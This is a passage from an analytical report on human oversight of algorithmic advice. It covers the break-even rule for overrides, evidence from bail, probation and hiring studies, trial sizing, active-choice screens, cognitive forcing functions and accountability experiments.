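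The table shows the rule applied to two possible redesigns and 1,000 cases, 100 of which have wrong advice. The calculations here and in the rest of this subsection are this report's own.

| | Before | Redesign A | Redesign B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice overridden | 30% | 55% | 55% |
| Right advice overridden | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Compliance errors | 70 | 45 | 45 |
| Rejection errors | 45 | 63 | 90 |
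| Total errors | 115 | 108 | 135 |
| Total overrides | 75 | 118 | 145 |

Both redesigns prevent 25 compliance errors. Redesign A adds 18 rejection errors, so total errors fall by 7, while B adds 45, so they rise by 20. Counting only overrides, or only the wrong advice that people caught, would give no reason to prefer A. The redesigns would break even if the share of right advice that people override rose from 5 to about 7.8 percent.

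Always following the tool would have produced 100 errors, fewer than any column in the table. Redesign A reduces the net harm from overrides, but they still cause more errors than they prevent. For overrides to reduce errors overall, w must be more than nine times r. If people override 55 percent of wrong advice, they can override no more than about 6.1 percent of right advice. An organization should therefore compare a redesign with always following the tool as well as with the old workflow, even if the law requires it to keep a person in charge.

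Accuracy and costs change the required ratio a great deal:

| Accuracy of the advice | Equal costs | Compliance error costs three times as much | Rejection error costs three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 0.8 | 7 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.3 | 12 |
| 90% | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 95% | 19 | 6.3 | 57 |

Which error is worse depends on what the tool recommends. In the earlier hiring example, a bad hire does three times as much harm as a missed good one, so wrongly following "hire" advice is the worse error, and the required ratio at 90 percent accuracy is 3. After "do not hire" advice, wrongly overriding is the worse error, and the ratio is 27. A redesign could pass the test for one kind of recommendation and fail it for the other, so evaluations should report the two shares separately for each kind. People may also treat the two kinds very differently. The judges in the study by Angelova and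 colleagues overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain.

When there are more than two options, overriding wrong advice does not guarantee a right decision. A doctor who rejects a dose that is too high may choose one that is too low. In such cases, w should count only the overrides that lead to an acceptable answer.

### How good overrides are in practice

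The rule makes it important to know how good people's overrides already are. Three large American studies found that overrides were poor on average, though each study had to work around something that could not be observed.

Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, examined 259,571 people under federal supervision after a conviction. Probation officers score each person on 15 risk factors, and the total places the person in one of four risk levels. An officer who disagrees can change the level but must write a full justification and get a supervisor's approval. Officers made 13,228 such discretionary overrides, nearly all of them upward. (Policy overrides, most of them for sex offenders, made up the rest.)

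Everyone in the study lived in the community, so the researchers could track rearrests for all of them over two years. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that someone who was later rearrested had a higher risk level than someone who was not, with ties counting as half. A coin toss scores 0.50. Among people with discretionary overrides, the original levels scored 0.67 and the officers' levels 0.63. Of those whose scores had put them in the low/moderate level, 20.6 percent were rearrested, compared with 7.6 percent of those officers put there. Officers often cited drug problems and criminal history, which the score already included, so they may have counted the same facts twice.

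However, closer supervision may have prevented some arrests, which would make a good override look like a false alarm. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall rearrest rate was 15.0 percent under both the original and the adjusted levels, but the rate could not have changed because both sets of levels sort the same people and the same arrests.

Evidence from Georgia suggests that the concern is justified. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) compared parolees near the cut-offs between supervision levels, using the random assignment of parole officers. Raising someone's supervision above the recommended level reduced rearrests, while lowering it had no significant effect. The authors, one of whom worked for the agency that supplied the data, see this as support for officers' discretion. The result is evidence that supervision affects arrests, but it does not establish that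 officers chose the right people, because closer supervision might have worked equally well on parolees picked at random.

Bail studies face a more basic obstacle called selective labels, which means that researchers can observe pretrial misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) only among released defendants. Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a mid-Atlantic city. They compared each judge's misconduct rate with the rate the algorithm would have produced if it had released the same share of defendants, so that judges weren't penalized merely for being lenient. To estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, they relied on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges release almost everyone below a given risk score, so the misconduct rate among their defendants below that score approximates the rate for all defendants below it.

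On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. This result depends on extrapolating from the pattern among lenient judges to defendants whom nobody released. Without that extrapolation, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. Several ways of extrapolating gave similar results, so the main finding is fairly secure for this court. These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing and rarely questioned the defendant. Judges who do question defendants have more to add, so the finding may not apply to other courts.

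*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that used a job test to rate applicants green, yellow or red. An exception meant hiring a yellow applicant while passing over a green one, or a red applicant over a better-rated one. Across 445 managers, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, with tenure 6 to 7 percent shorter for a one-standard-deviation increase in the exception rate. Their hires' output per hour, which the researchers could see for about a quarter of the workers, was no better.

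The study has no outcomes for applicants who were never hired, but firms passed over some applicants at first and hired them in a later month. Passed-over green applicants stayed about 14 percent longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, but only about 4 percent longer than the yellow ones, and the second difference is too imprecise to rely on. The researchers also had no record of job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned her down would appear to have overridden the test. The researchers added controls for this possibility and got similar results, but they did not assign managers at random.

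More recent work is less discouraging about some professions. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) examined a randomized trial of college advising in which an algorithm flagged students who might need help, and found suggestive evidence that advisers' judgment improved students' results. According to a summary in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly based on context that the algorithm lacked. Advisers who know their students have information that a bail judge reading a report lacks. But the same paper also cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. Overrides targeted this poorly could fail the break-even test regardless of how many there were.

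None of these studies measures the overrides that people now hold back from making and that a redesign would add. If fear of blame keeps people from overriding unless they are very sure, these additional overrides will tend to be less reliable than the existing ones. In the random-number example from McLaughlin and Spiess's model, 83 percent of overrides are right when a wrong override carries an extra loss of 1. Removing that loss adds 83 overrides per 1,000 recommendations, of which about 58 percent are right (own arithmetic). The added overrides still reduce total errors, but by less than the accuracy of existing overrides would suggest. Past data can therefore provide evidence against a redesign, but measuring its effect requires a trial.

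### Designing the trial

The simplest trial would randomly assign each case to the old screen or the new one, but the same clinician would then see both. If she has to give reasons for half of her cases, she may start looking for reasons in the other half too, and the trial will then understate the effect. It is safer to randomize by clinician, or by team if colleagues discuss cases or answer to the same supervisor.

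Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with the way behavior changes as people get used to a tool. They demonstrate that randomizing by decision gives biased estimates when people come to trust the tool too much, start ignoring its alerts or gradually learn when to rely on it. They separate three effects:

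- The immediate effect is the change when someone uses the tool for the first time.
- The habituation effect is the difference between a long-time user and a first-time user at the same date.
- The skilling effect is the difference, once the tool is gone, between a former user and someone who never had it.

The immediate and habituation effects add up to the total effect of using the tool throughout. All three also apply to a new workflow. Suppose an active-choice screen raises the share of wrong advice overridden by 15 percentage points in its first week, but clinicians soon learn to click "accept" without thinking, and this habituation reduces the gain by 12 points. A one-week trial would show a gain five times as large as the lasting gain of 3 points.

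Wang and Baiocchi propose estimating all three effects by having some people use the tool throughout, others never use it, and the rest start or stop on staggered dates. In a trial of a redesign, the people who never use the new design would keep the old workflow. The groups that switch back can show whether good habits formed with the new screen persist without it. A hospital that needs only the total effect can estimate it with fewer people by comparing two groups, as long as it analyzes the final months separately.

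Follow-up should also cover changes in outside pressure. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, elections altered judges' decisions only briefly and hardly affected misconduct. If a trial ran only during an inspection or a public scandal, evaluators could mistake a similar temporary shift for an effect of the redesign.

Both groups should answer the staff survey's paired questions about felt responsibility. If people override more wrong advice but the gap between their answers stays the same, the redesign is probably working in some other way, perhaps by making them examine each case more carefully. If the gap closes but decisions do not improve, unequal responsibility was not holding people back. The questions may themselves make people think about responsibility, so both groups should answer them at the same few points rather than after every case.

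The trial also has to establish which advice was wrong. The software should log its recommendation in every case, including those where the clinician does not see it. Reviewers who judge the right answer should not know whether the clinician followed the tool. Where selective labels make it impossible to tell which advice was wrong, as in bail, the trial can compare totals for the two groups. Randomization makes the groups of defendants alike on average, so the new workflow is better if it leads to fewer people in jail and no more offenses per 1,000 defendants.

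The participants should be people who do the job. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, who don't risk losing a license or having to answer to a supervisor.

### How many cases a trial needs

An accurate tool makes the trial larger because wrong advice is rare. Suppose that people now override 30 percent of wrong advice and the organization hopes for 45 percent. With the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, the number of wrong recommendations needed in each group is

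(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.45 − 0.30)²,

which is about 160. At 90 percent accuracy, it takes about 1,600 cases per group to produce them (own arithmetic, here and below).

That is enough to show that people catch more wrong advice, but not that the redesign does more good than harm. If following wrong advice and overriding right advice are equally harmful, a rise of 1.7 points in the share of right advice overridden would cancel the 15-point gain in wrong advice caught. If that share starts at 5 percent, detecting the rise requires about 3,400 cases per group. Even if the share does not rise, the estimate from a trial with 1,600 cases per group would be 15 fewer errors per 1,000 cases, give or take about 18.

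| What the trial should detect | Cases per group |
|---|---|
| Rise in wrong advice overridden from 30% to 45% | 1,600 |
| Rise in right advice overridden from 5% to 6.7% | 3,400 |
| Net saving of 15 errors per 1,000 cases | 4,600 |

These figures assume that cases are independent. But some clinicians override more than others, so 80 cases from one clinician contain less information than one case from each of 80 clinicians. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of relevant recommendations per clinician and ρ is the share of variation that comes from differences between clinicians. If each clinician handles 80 cases and ρ is 0.05, m is 8 for wrong advice and the sample grows by 35 percent, to 27 clinicians per group. For right advice, m is 72 and the sample must be about four and a half times as large, or nearly 200 clinicians per group.

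Recruiting more clinicians therefore helps more than collecting more cases from each one. Records from before the trial also help, because comparing clinicians with their own earlier override rates removes some of the variation between them. Planted test cases with known answers, like those *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes, can make up for a shortage of wrong recommendations. The organization should set its cost ratio before it sees any results, because that ratio determines how large a rise in overrides of correct advice it will accept. Otherwise, it will be tempted to choose a ratio that makes the new workflow look worthwhile.

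## Making acceptance an explicit choice

If staff follow a tool's advice partly because overriding it takes more work, or because following it hardly feels like a decision, one remedy is to redesign the screen so that they must actively choose whether to accept or override the advice. Accepting it then becomes as deliberate as overriding it.

### Building the screen

Suppose a hospital's software advises doctors on whether a patient needs a scan. When it recommends one, it opens an order with every field filled in and a single large button marked "Confirm." A doctor who agrees clicks once, while one who disagrees has to cancel the order, pick a reason from a menu and click through a warning. The record then shows acceptance as a routine order and disagreement as an "override" under the doctor's name.

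An active-choice version could work like this:

1. The screen shows the patient's details and the recommendation, with no option selected or highlighted.
2. Two buttons of the same size and color read "I judge that this patient needs a scan" and "I judge that this patient does not need a scan." Neither says "accept" or "override."
3. Each choice takes one click and the same signature. If the doctor orders the scan, the software fills in the routine details afterwards, so ordering takes no more work than declining.
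4. The record names the doctor as the author of the decision, whichever it was, and stores the tool's recommendation in a separate field.
5. If the doctor closes the screen without choosing, the case goes onto a list of undecided patients.

The last step prevents acceptance from becoming the default again. If the software sent the recommended order after an hour without a response, following the advice would again require no action.

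When there are more than two options, rejecting advice can take more effort than accepting it, even if the two buttons are equally prominent. A doctor who rejects a recommended dose has to choose another, while one who accepts it only has to click. Designers can remove this difference by having every doctor type in the dose, but some will then make typing errors that a prefilled form would have prevented.

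The new screen may affect blame as well as effort, because following the tool now leaves as clear a trace as overriding it.

### Why an explicit choice may attract more blame

People usually judge someone less harshly for letting a wrong happen than for actively doing it. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban (2012) found this omission effect in all twelve offenses they tested, including ones involving property, food, sex and group loyalty.

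One explanation is that omissions leave little evidence that anyone made a choice. *The omission effect in moral cognition* (2011) tested this idea with stories about people who could have rescued a victim. In one version, the person opted out of the rescue by pressing a button that clearly had no effect on the victim but proved that the person had decided not to help. Participants condemned this person as harshly as someone who had directly caused the death.

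A doctor whose software acts unless she intervenes is like a bystander who does nothing. When she signs "I judge that this patient does not need a scan," she leaves the kind of evidence that the button left. If the patient turns out to have a tumor, she will find it harder to say that the system made the decision.

Companion experiments by the same research group suggest that people anticipate this difference and exploit it. In the first, 225 people played an online game in which one player started with a dollar. A second player could take 10 cents, take 90 cents, or let a 15-second timer run out. If the timer ran out, the second player received 85 cents and the first got nothing, which left both worse off than if the second player had taken 90 cents. Even so, 28 percent of the second players let it run out. When a third player could fine them up to 30 cents, the figure rose to 51 percent.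 The average fine was 14 cents for letting the timer run out and 21 cents for taking 90 cents, a difference that more than made up for the 5 cents they gave up.

The researchers then gave new participants the same game but replaced the timer with an explicit option to take 85 cents and leave nothing. Only 15 percent chose it when they could be fined, and the average fine was the maximum, 30 cents. Making the choice explicit doubled the fine for the same outcome and made players much less likely to choose it. But the players who lost the money did not see letting the timer run out as significantly less wrong than taking 90 cents. Injured patients may likewise care little whether the doctor acted or did nothing.

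These experiments concern moral blame for selfish or callous behavior. A doctor who follows a tool in good faith is neither selfish nor callous, and following is not always an omission. She follows advice against a scan by doing nothing, but she follows advice to operate by operating and overrides it by holding back. In the cancer vignette used by Tobia, Tacconelli and their colleagues, the doctor gave a dose in every version, yet respondents thought worse of a doctor who rejected standard advice. An explicit "accept" button would not reduce that part of the asymmetry.

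Where the omission effect does apply, requiring an explicit choice increases the blame for wrongly following advice without changing the blame for wrongly overriding it. As the hiring example showed, equal penalties can distort decisions when one error does much more harm than the other. Equal effort does not have this problem, so the case for equalizing effort is stronger than the case for using the record to spread blame.

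The record also matters less if nobody believes that following advice is a decision. In another money game, 210 participants in Australia could harm someone either by pressing a button or by failing to press one that would have undone the harm. Those who thought it was equally fair to punish harmful actions and harmful failures to act were the most likely to punish both. A hospital that wants staff to take responsibility for following advice may need to state that responsibility in its rules as well as on its screens.

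### Active choice in health records

Hospitals already use active choice prompts to remind doctors about treatments they might overlook. Mitesh Patel of the University of Pennsylvania told HCPLive, in *Nudge prompts ineffective for increasing statin prescribing rates*, that such prompts are common but hospitals often do not test them rigorously against alternatives. His group ran such a test with prompts for statins, which reduce the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

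The trial covered 82 cardiologists at 16 practices and 11,693 patients, according to SPS's *Effect of Passive Choice and Active Choice Interventions*, a summary for British health professionals. One group of cardiologists saw the recommendation only if they opened an alert. In the active-choice group, an alert interrupted the cardiologists and asked them to accept or decline the treatment. Healio reported in *Indicating statin eligibility in health records may not change prescribing rates* (2020) that they could not go further into the patient's record until they answered. A third group received no alert.

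After six months, the share of patients prescribed a statin at the recommended dose had risen from 41.2 to 44.5 percent in the active-choice group and from 41.8 to 42.6 percent in the group without alerts, MedPage Today reports in *EHR Nudges for Statin Prescribing*. The extra gain of 2.5 percentage points was not statistically significant, but with only 28 cardiologists in the active-choice group, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. Active choice did significantly increase prescribing at the best dose for patients who already had disease caused by fatty deposits in their arteries. This result is plausible because these patients have the most to gain, but it needs confirmation because it comes from one subgroup of a trial that found no significant overall effect.

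Patel's group had earlier found that active-choice prompts increased orders for flu vaccines, colonoscopies and mammograms. Those studies were observational, so other changes may have contributed.

None of this shows how active choice affects a doctor's willingness to override wrong advice. In the statin trial, the default was to override, because a cardiologist who ignored the recommendation left the patient without a statin. Active choice should therefore increase following, as the researchers hoped. In the scan example, the default is to follow, so active choice should increase overriding. The trial also measured only how often doctors prescribed the drug and did not identify the patients for whom the recommendation was wrong.

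The prompt was also not fully symmetrical. The University of Pennsylvania's *Active choice framing increase statin prescribing* describes it as proposing a specific dose for the cardiologist to "accept or dismiss." Dismissing an alert is closer to clearing it from the screen than to judging that a patient does not need a drug.

### Making people think before they accept

Most tests with algorithmic advice have changed more than the buttons for accepting or overriding it. Cognitive forcing functions, such as checklists or pauses before a diagnosis, interrupt quick, automatic decisions and push people to think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) introduced these functions to research on AI advice through an experiment.

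Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals. For each one, they had to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavor but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants had no AI, and others saw its suggestion and an explanation at once, in some cases with a note of how confident it was. The rest used one of three forcing functions:

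- In the on-demand version, the suggestion appeared only if the participant clicked a button.
- In the update version, the participant answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer.
- In the wait version, the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

The researchers found no significant differences between the three and pooled them:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing functions |
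|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong choice of ingredient followed | – | 64% | 48% |
| Ingredient and replacement both right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Ingredient and replacement both right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing functions reduced compliance errors, but on the questions the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall performance barely changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the table implies that the share of people who removed the right ingredient when the AI was right fell from about 72 to 67 percent (my arithmetic, here and in the next paragraph). *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise describes the forcing functions as reducing reliance on both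 right and wrong suggestions.

If advice is right 75 percent of the time and all errors are equally harmful, the break-even rule requires people to catch at least three more percentage points of wrong advice for each point of right advice they lose. The ratio was about 3.8 for the choice of ingredient, a small net gain, and about 1.3 for the whole task, a small net loss. Neither overall difference was statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that forcing functions improved decisions.

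It also suggests that active choice may do little by itself. Every participant had to select both ingredients from menus, so even those who saw the AI's suggestion immediately had no prefilled answer to confirm. They still followed 64 percent of its wrong ingredient choices. However, these were online workers with little at stake, and effort and blame were probably not why they followed the AI.

Participants found the forcing functions more complex than seeing the suggestion at once. Across all the designs, they did best on questions with wrong suggestions when using the ones they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Among high scorers, forcing functions reduced the share of wrong ingredient choices they followed from 77 to 57 percent. Among low scorers, it fell from 50 to 37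 percent, which was not statistically significant. Only the high scorers liked and trusted the forcing functions significantly less.

More recent experiments have had mixed results. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which leave users to work out the rest themselves. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. They followed fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, but they followed the fewest with a full explanation, which made the advice easier to check.

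In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks in which an AI had produced both a plan and a draft. Three of the tasks contained planted errors. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and the group that considered changes accepted the most. Only the difference between those two groups was statistically significant, so the raw results do not show that either exercise was better than none.

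The paper's adjusted analysis makes the result harder to interpret. According to this analysis, looking for assumptions made people less accurate than the control group, although in the raw figures they were more accurate. The faulty drafts also appear easier to judge than the sound ones, which is the reverse of the raw figures. The analysis may have been predicting mistakes instead of correct answers, in which case it would support the assumptions exercise. Participants thought that considering changes was the more helpful exercise.

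The least encouraging result comes from a task closer to professional work, psychiatric judgments about the risk of violence. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into these judgments (n = 373), according to a summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), and they did particularly badly with people low in need for cognition. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva suggests in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* that professionals in high-stakes fields may tolerate more friction than consumers do. Even if he is right, that would not show that the friction improves their decisions.

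### Responsibility when only one option is left

None of these experiments on forcing functions measured whether people felt more responsible for the outcome. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) measured this while varying how much choice an AI left to its human overseer.

Their 274 online participants watched ten videos of a delivery drone. The drone got into trouble near the end of each video, for example because of strong wind or a failing battery. The participant then had up to seven seconds to choose what it should do. The screen always listed six actions, but for some participants the AI had grayed out all but four, two or one of them. The version with one selectable action resembles the prefilled order with its "Confirm" button. Participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2 percent of cases.

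In the first nine rounds, exactly one of the six actions saved the drone, and the AI never grayed out that action. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

Participants who could select only one action felt significantly less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and understood it less well. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between participants with two options and those with six. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing felt responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. Two real alternatives may therefore be enough for an active-choice screen.

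Participants with less choice did not hold the developer more responsible. The results for the AI are less clear, because the paper's abstract reports no change while its results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one and six options.

*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), the companion paper on the same experiment, adds that the effects of restriction grew over the ten rounds. People with one option felt less and less autonomous compared with the others and found the task less meaningful. Among participants with at least two options, accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher for each extra point on the autonomy scale. But participants learned after each round whether they had saved the drone, so success may have made them feel more autonomous, rather than feeling autonomous making them more accurate.

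This experiment comes closest to measuring felt responsibility and accuracy together, but it cannot show whether one improves the other. It measured accuracy in the first nine rounds, when the AI never ruled out the right action, and responsibility in the tenth, when no action could succeed. Participants with one option were the most accurate because they had little chance to make a mistake, and they felt the least responsible because they had almost nothing to decide. Participants who felt more responsible never had an opportunity to show it by catching bad advice. A better test would compare a prefilled order with an active choice, include some wrong recommendations that people could detect, and ask about responsibility after both kinds of decision.

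### Clicking by reflex, and signing without checking

People can learn to press "I judge that this patient needs a scan" as automatically as they press "Confirm." Decision times may give an early warning of this. In the drone experiment, people with one option sped up from about 4.0 seconds in the first round to 2.9 in the fifth, and those with six options from about 4.1 to 3.3 (own arithmetic from the companion paper's model), so faster clicking may reflect practice as well as inattention. If doctors regularly decide in less time than it takes to read the case, practice no longer plausibly explains their speed. Planted cases with faulty advice can then show whether they are still checking.

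Randomly swapping the buttons' positions would make reflexive clicking harder, but it would also cause some doctors to order the opposite of what they intended. Asking doctors to enter the decision, such as the dose, is safer because a careless entry is easier to notice.

Active choice also slows down cases where the advice is right. Suppose that confirming a prefilled order takes 2 seconds and overriding it takes 40, while an active choice takes 10 seconds either way. For 100 cases with 10 overrides, the total time rises from just under 10 minutes to nearly 17 (own arithmetic, here and below). A 30-second wait like the one Buçinca and colleagues tested would add 50 minutes. If the hospital instead kept the "Confirm" button and cut overrides to 5 seconds, the same cases would take less than 4 minutes, and overriding would take only 3 seconds longer than confirming. If effort is the main problem,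 removing steps from the override may be the better remedy.

Hospitals could also limit the delay by using forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision, as Buçinca and colleagues propose. Doctors might then assume that advice is safe when they aren't interrupted, which would be a problem if the tool gave wrong advice with high confidence. Another option is to have doctors make the choice outside the consultation. In the University of Pennsylvania's PRESCRIBE trial, some primary care doctors received a list of patients who qualified for a statin but had never had one, with relevant information about each, and chose whether to order one for each patient.

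The most serious risk is that the new screen makes people answerable for advice they cannot check. In the rescue experiments, people who pressed the inert button were condemned even though it affected nobody's fate. Similarly, a doctor who signs "I judge" without the time or information to judge may take on blame without gaining control. Faas and colleagues argue that people are responsible for an outcome only if they contributed to it and understood the situation well enough. They warn that overseers who lack real control can become scapegoats, and that designers may offer "pseudo-choices" to make oversight look meaningful.

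*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* gives the example of an AI that screens patients for heart conditions reliably for months, then malfunctions and starts missing heart murmurs. A doctor who sees only the AI's output will not notice, however carefully the designer has worded the buttons, so she has to listen to some of the patients' hearts herself. Checking also has to be quick enough to be worth doing. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking took less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

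Before introducing an "I judge" button, a hospital should test doctors on cases with known answers, giving them the same information and time limits as the real screen. If they override right advice as often as wrong advice, the screen should not describe their clicks as judgments. A third button, "I cannot assess this," could send a case the doctor cannot judge to someone with the time and information to decide. The hospital would have to track how often doctors use this button, since passing on the decision could easily become the new default.

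## Holding people to account for agreement as well as disagreement

A signature under "I judge that this patient needs a scan" records who made the decision but not why. Organizations that want reasons often ask for them only when someone overrides the tool. Asking for reasons after agreement too would remove that difference, but it would create a lot of paperwork because most decisions agree with the tool. The extra paperwork is worthwhile only if having to answer for a decision makes people better at catching wrong advice.

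### Telling, asking and requiring reasons

A hospital can tell doctors that they are responsible for the final decision, warn them that they may have to explain it, or make them write down their reasons before the order goes through. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) distinguishes the first two, defining responsibility as an obligation and accountability as being prepared to explain what one did.

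In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the three ways of holding people to account work differently. Telling people they are responsible takes none of their time and can only change how they feel about the outcome. Making them expect questions adds a possible penalty for a decision they cannot defend. Requiring written reasons adds effort whether or not the decision is right.

A hospital that only wants to equalize the effort of following and overriding advice can abolish the override form. Requiring no reasons for either choice is as symmetric as requiring them for both, and it takes staff no time. Requiring reasons for both is justified only if the reasons, or the expectation of having to give them, improve decisions.

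### Accountability in simulated cockpits

Much of the early research on this question used flight simulators. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka shows how often people follow wrong advice when nobody holds them to account. Eighty students monitored gauges and a map, and half of them had an automated aid that told them what to do. The aid gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right, but those with the aid still followed an average of 3.92 of the six, or about 65 percent. They did so even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing that about 82 percent of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94 percent.

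Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) found in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* that people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less prone to automation bias. But careful people may be more likely to see themselves as accountable. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) dealt with this problem by making only some participants accountable. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions checked the automation more and made better decisions, according to *Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023).

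In both cases accountability was symmetric. People answered for how well they did, and a wrong decision counted against them whether they had followed or overridden the aid. Neither result shows what would have happened if they had needed to explain only their overrides.

The method had no significant effect on professionals' performance when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested it on airline pilots. The pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and the researchers told some of them that they would be accountable. The researchers later looked at the data again and found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same association among students and commercial pilots.

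One possible reason is that pilots already answer for the safety of their passengers, and an experimenter can add little to that. If so, reminding experienced doctors of their responsibility may also achieve little. The association between feeling accountable and checking does not show that a hospital could create the feeling, or that doing so would increase checking.

Mosier and colleagues also report that when the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to recall cues that they expected to see but that had not been there. A doctor who explains a decision at the end of the day may do the same in good faith. Organizations that collect reasons for decisions should therefore do so when the decision is made and check some of those reasons against the record.

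Two smaller experiments add a little evidence. In one, reported in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students looked for enemies in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers held accountable.

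Wilkins had 40 people play a game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. He told half of them that he would interview them afterwards, and the other half that he was not collecting data. The two groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in the person's and the partner's individual scores, but not in the combined score. The people who expected an interview did not rate themselves as significantly better prepared to justify their decisions.

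### Responsibility instructions in hiring

Kupfer and colleagues tested a responsibility instruction in a task closer to office work. Their 93 participants, 90 percent of them students, acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, they had ten minutes to choose the best five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated them. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognize an academic title. Participants could discover these mistakes only by opening the applicants' detailed profiles.

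A control group learned only how the dashboard worked. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that they should check all relevant information. The third group read that EU data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would later answer questions about their reasoning. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of being told they were responsible from the effect of expecting to explain themselves. Participants did not have to write down their reasons, and the researchers did not ask the promised questions.

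| | Control | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they had checked out of responsibility (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.70 | 3.50 |
| Pages of detailed ratings opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Pages of detailed ratings opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Right applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

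People in the third group were more likely to say they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible. But their click records show no significant increase in checking, and their choices were no better. An organization that evaluates a responsibility campaign by surveying its staff could easily conclude that the campaign had worked when it hadn't.

The warning about errors worked better. People who received it opened significantly more detail pages for the first job and spent more time on the chatbot interviews for the second, but they did not choose significantly better applicants. The control group already chose more than four of the five right applicants, which left little room for improvement.

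By my calculation, with about 30 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. For the first job, the *Check the box!* results are compatible with anything from 3.9 fewer to 8.2 more detail pages in the responsibility group than in the control group. The instruction may therefore have had a modest effect that the researchers missed.

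Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, describe an experiment with the same number of participants, the same jobs and the same instructions. It is almost certainly the same experiment, so their article is a further analysis rather than a replication. They add that participants made 31 of the 186 selections without opening a single profile, and that all 31 contained a mistake. In the remaining selections, people who spread their attention evenly across the applicants chose better. Neither the responsibility instruction nor the warning changed that relationship.

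### Answering for the process or for the outcome

Kupfer and colleagues suggest that their instruction may have failed because it made people responsible for the results of their decisions. They cite earlier research in which people performed better when they had to answer for how they reached a decision (process accountability), but not when they had to answer for its result (outcome accountability). The explanation fits the experiment imperfectly, because the instruction also told participants they would be asked about their reasoning, which is a form of process accountability.

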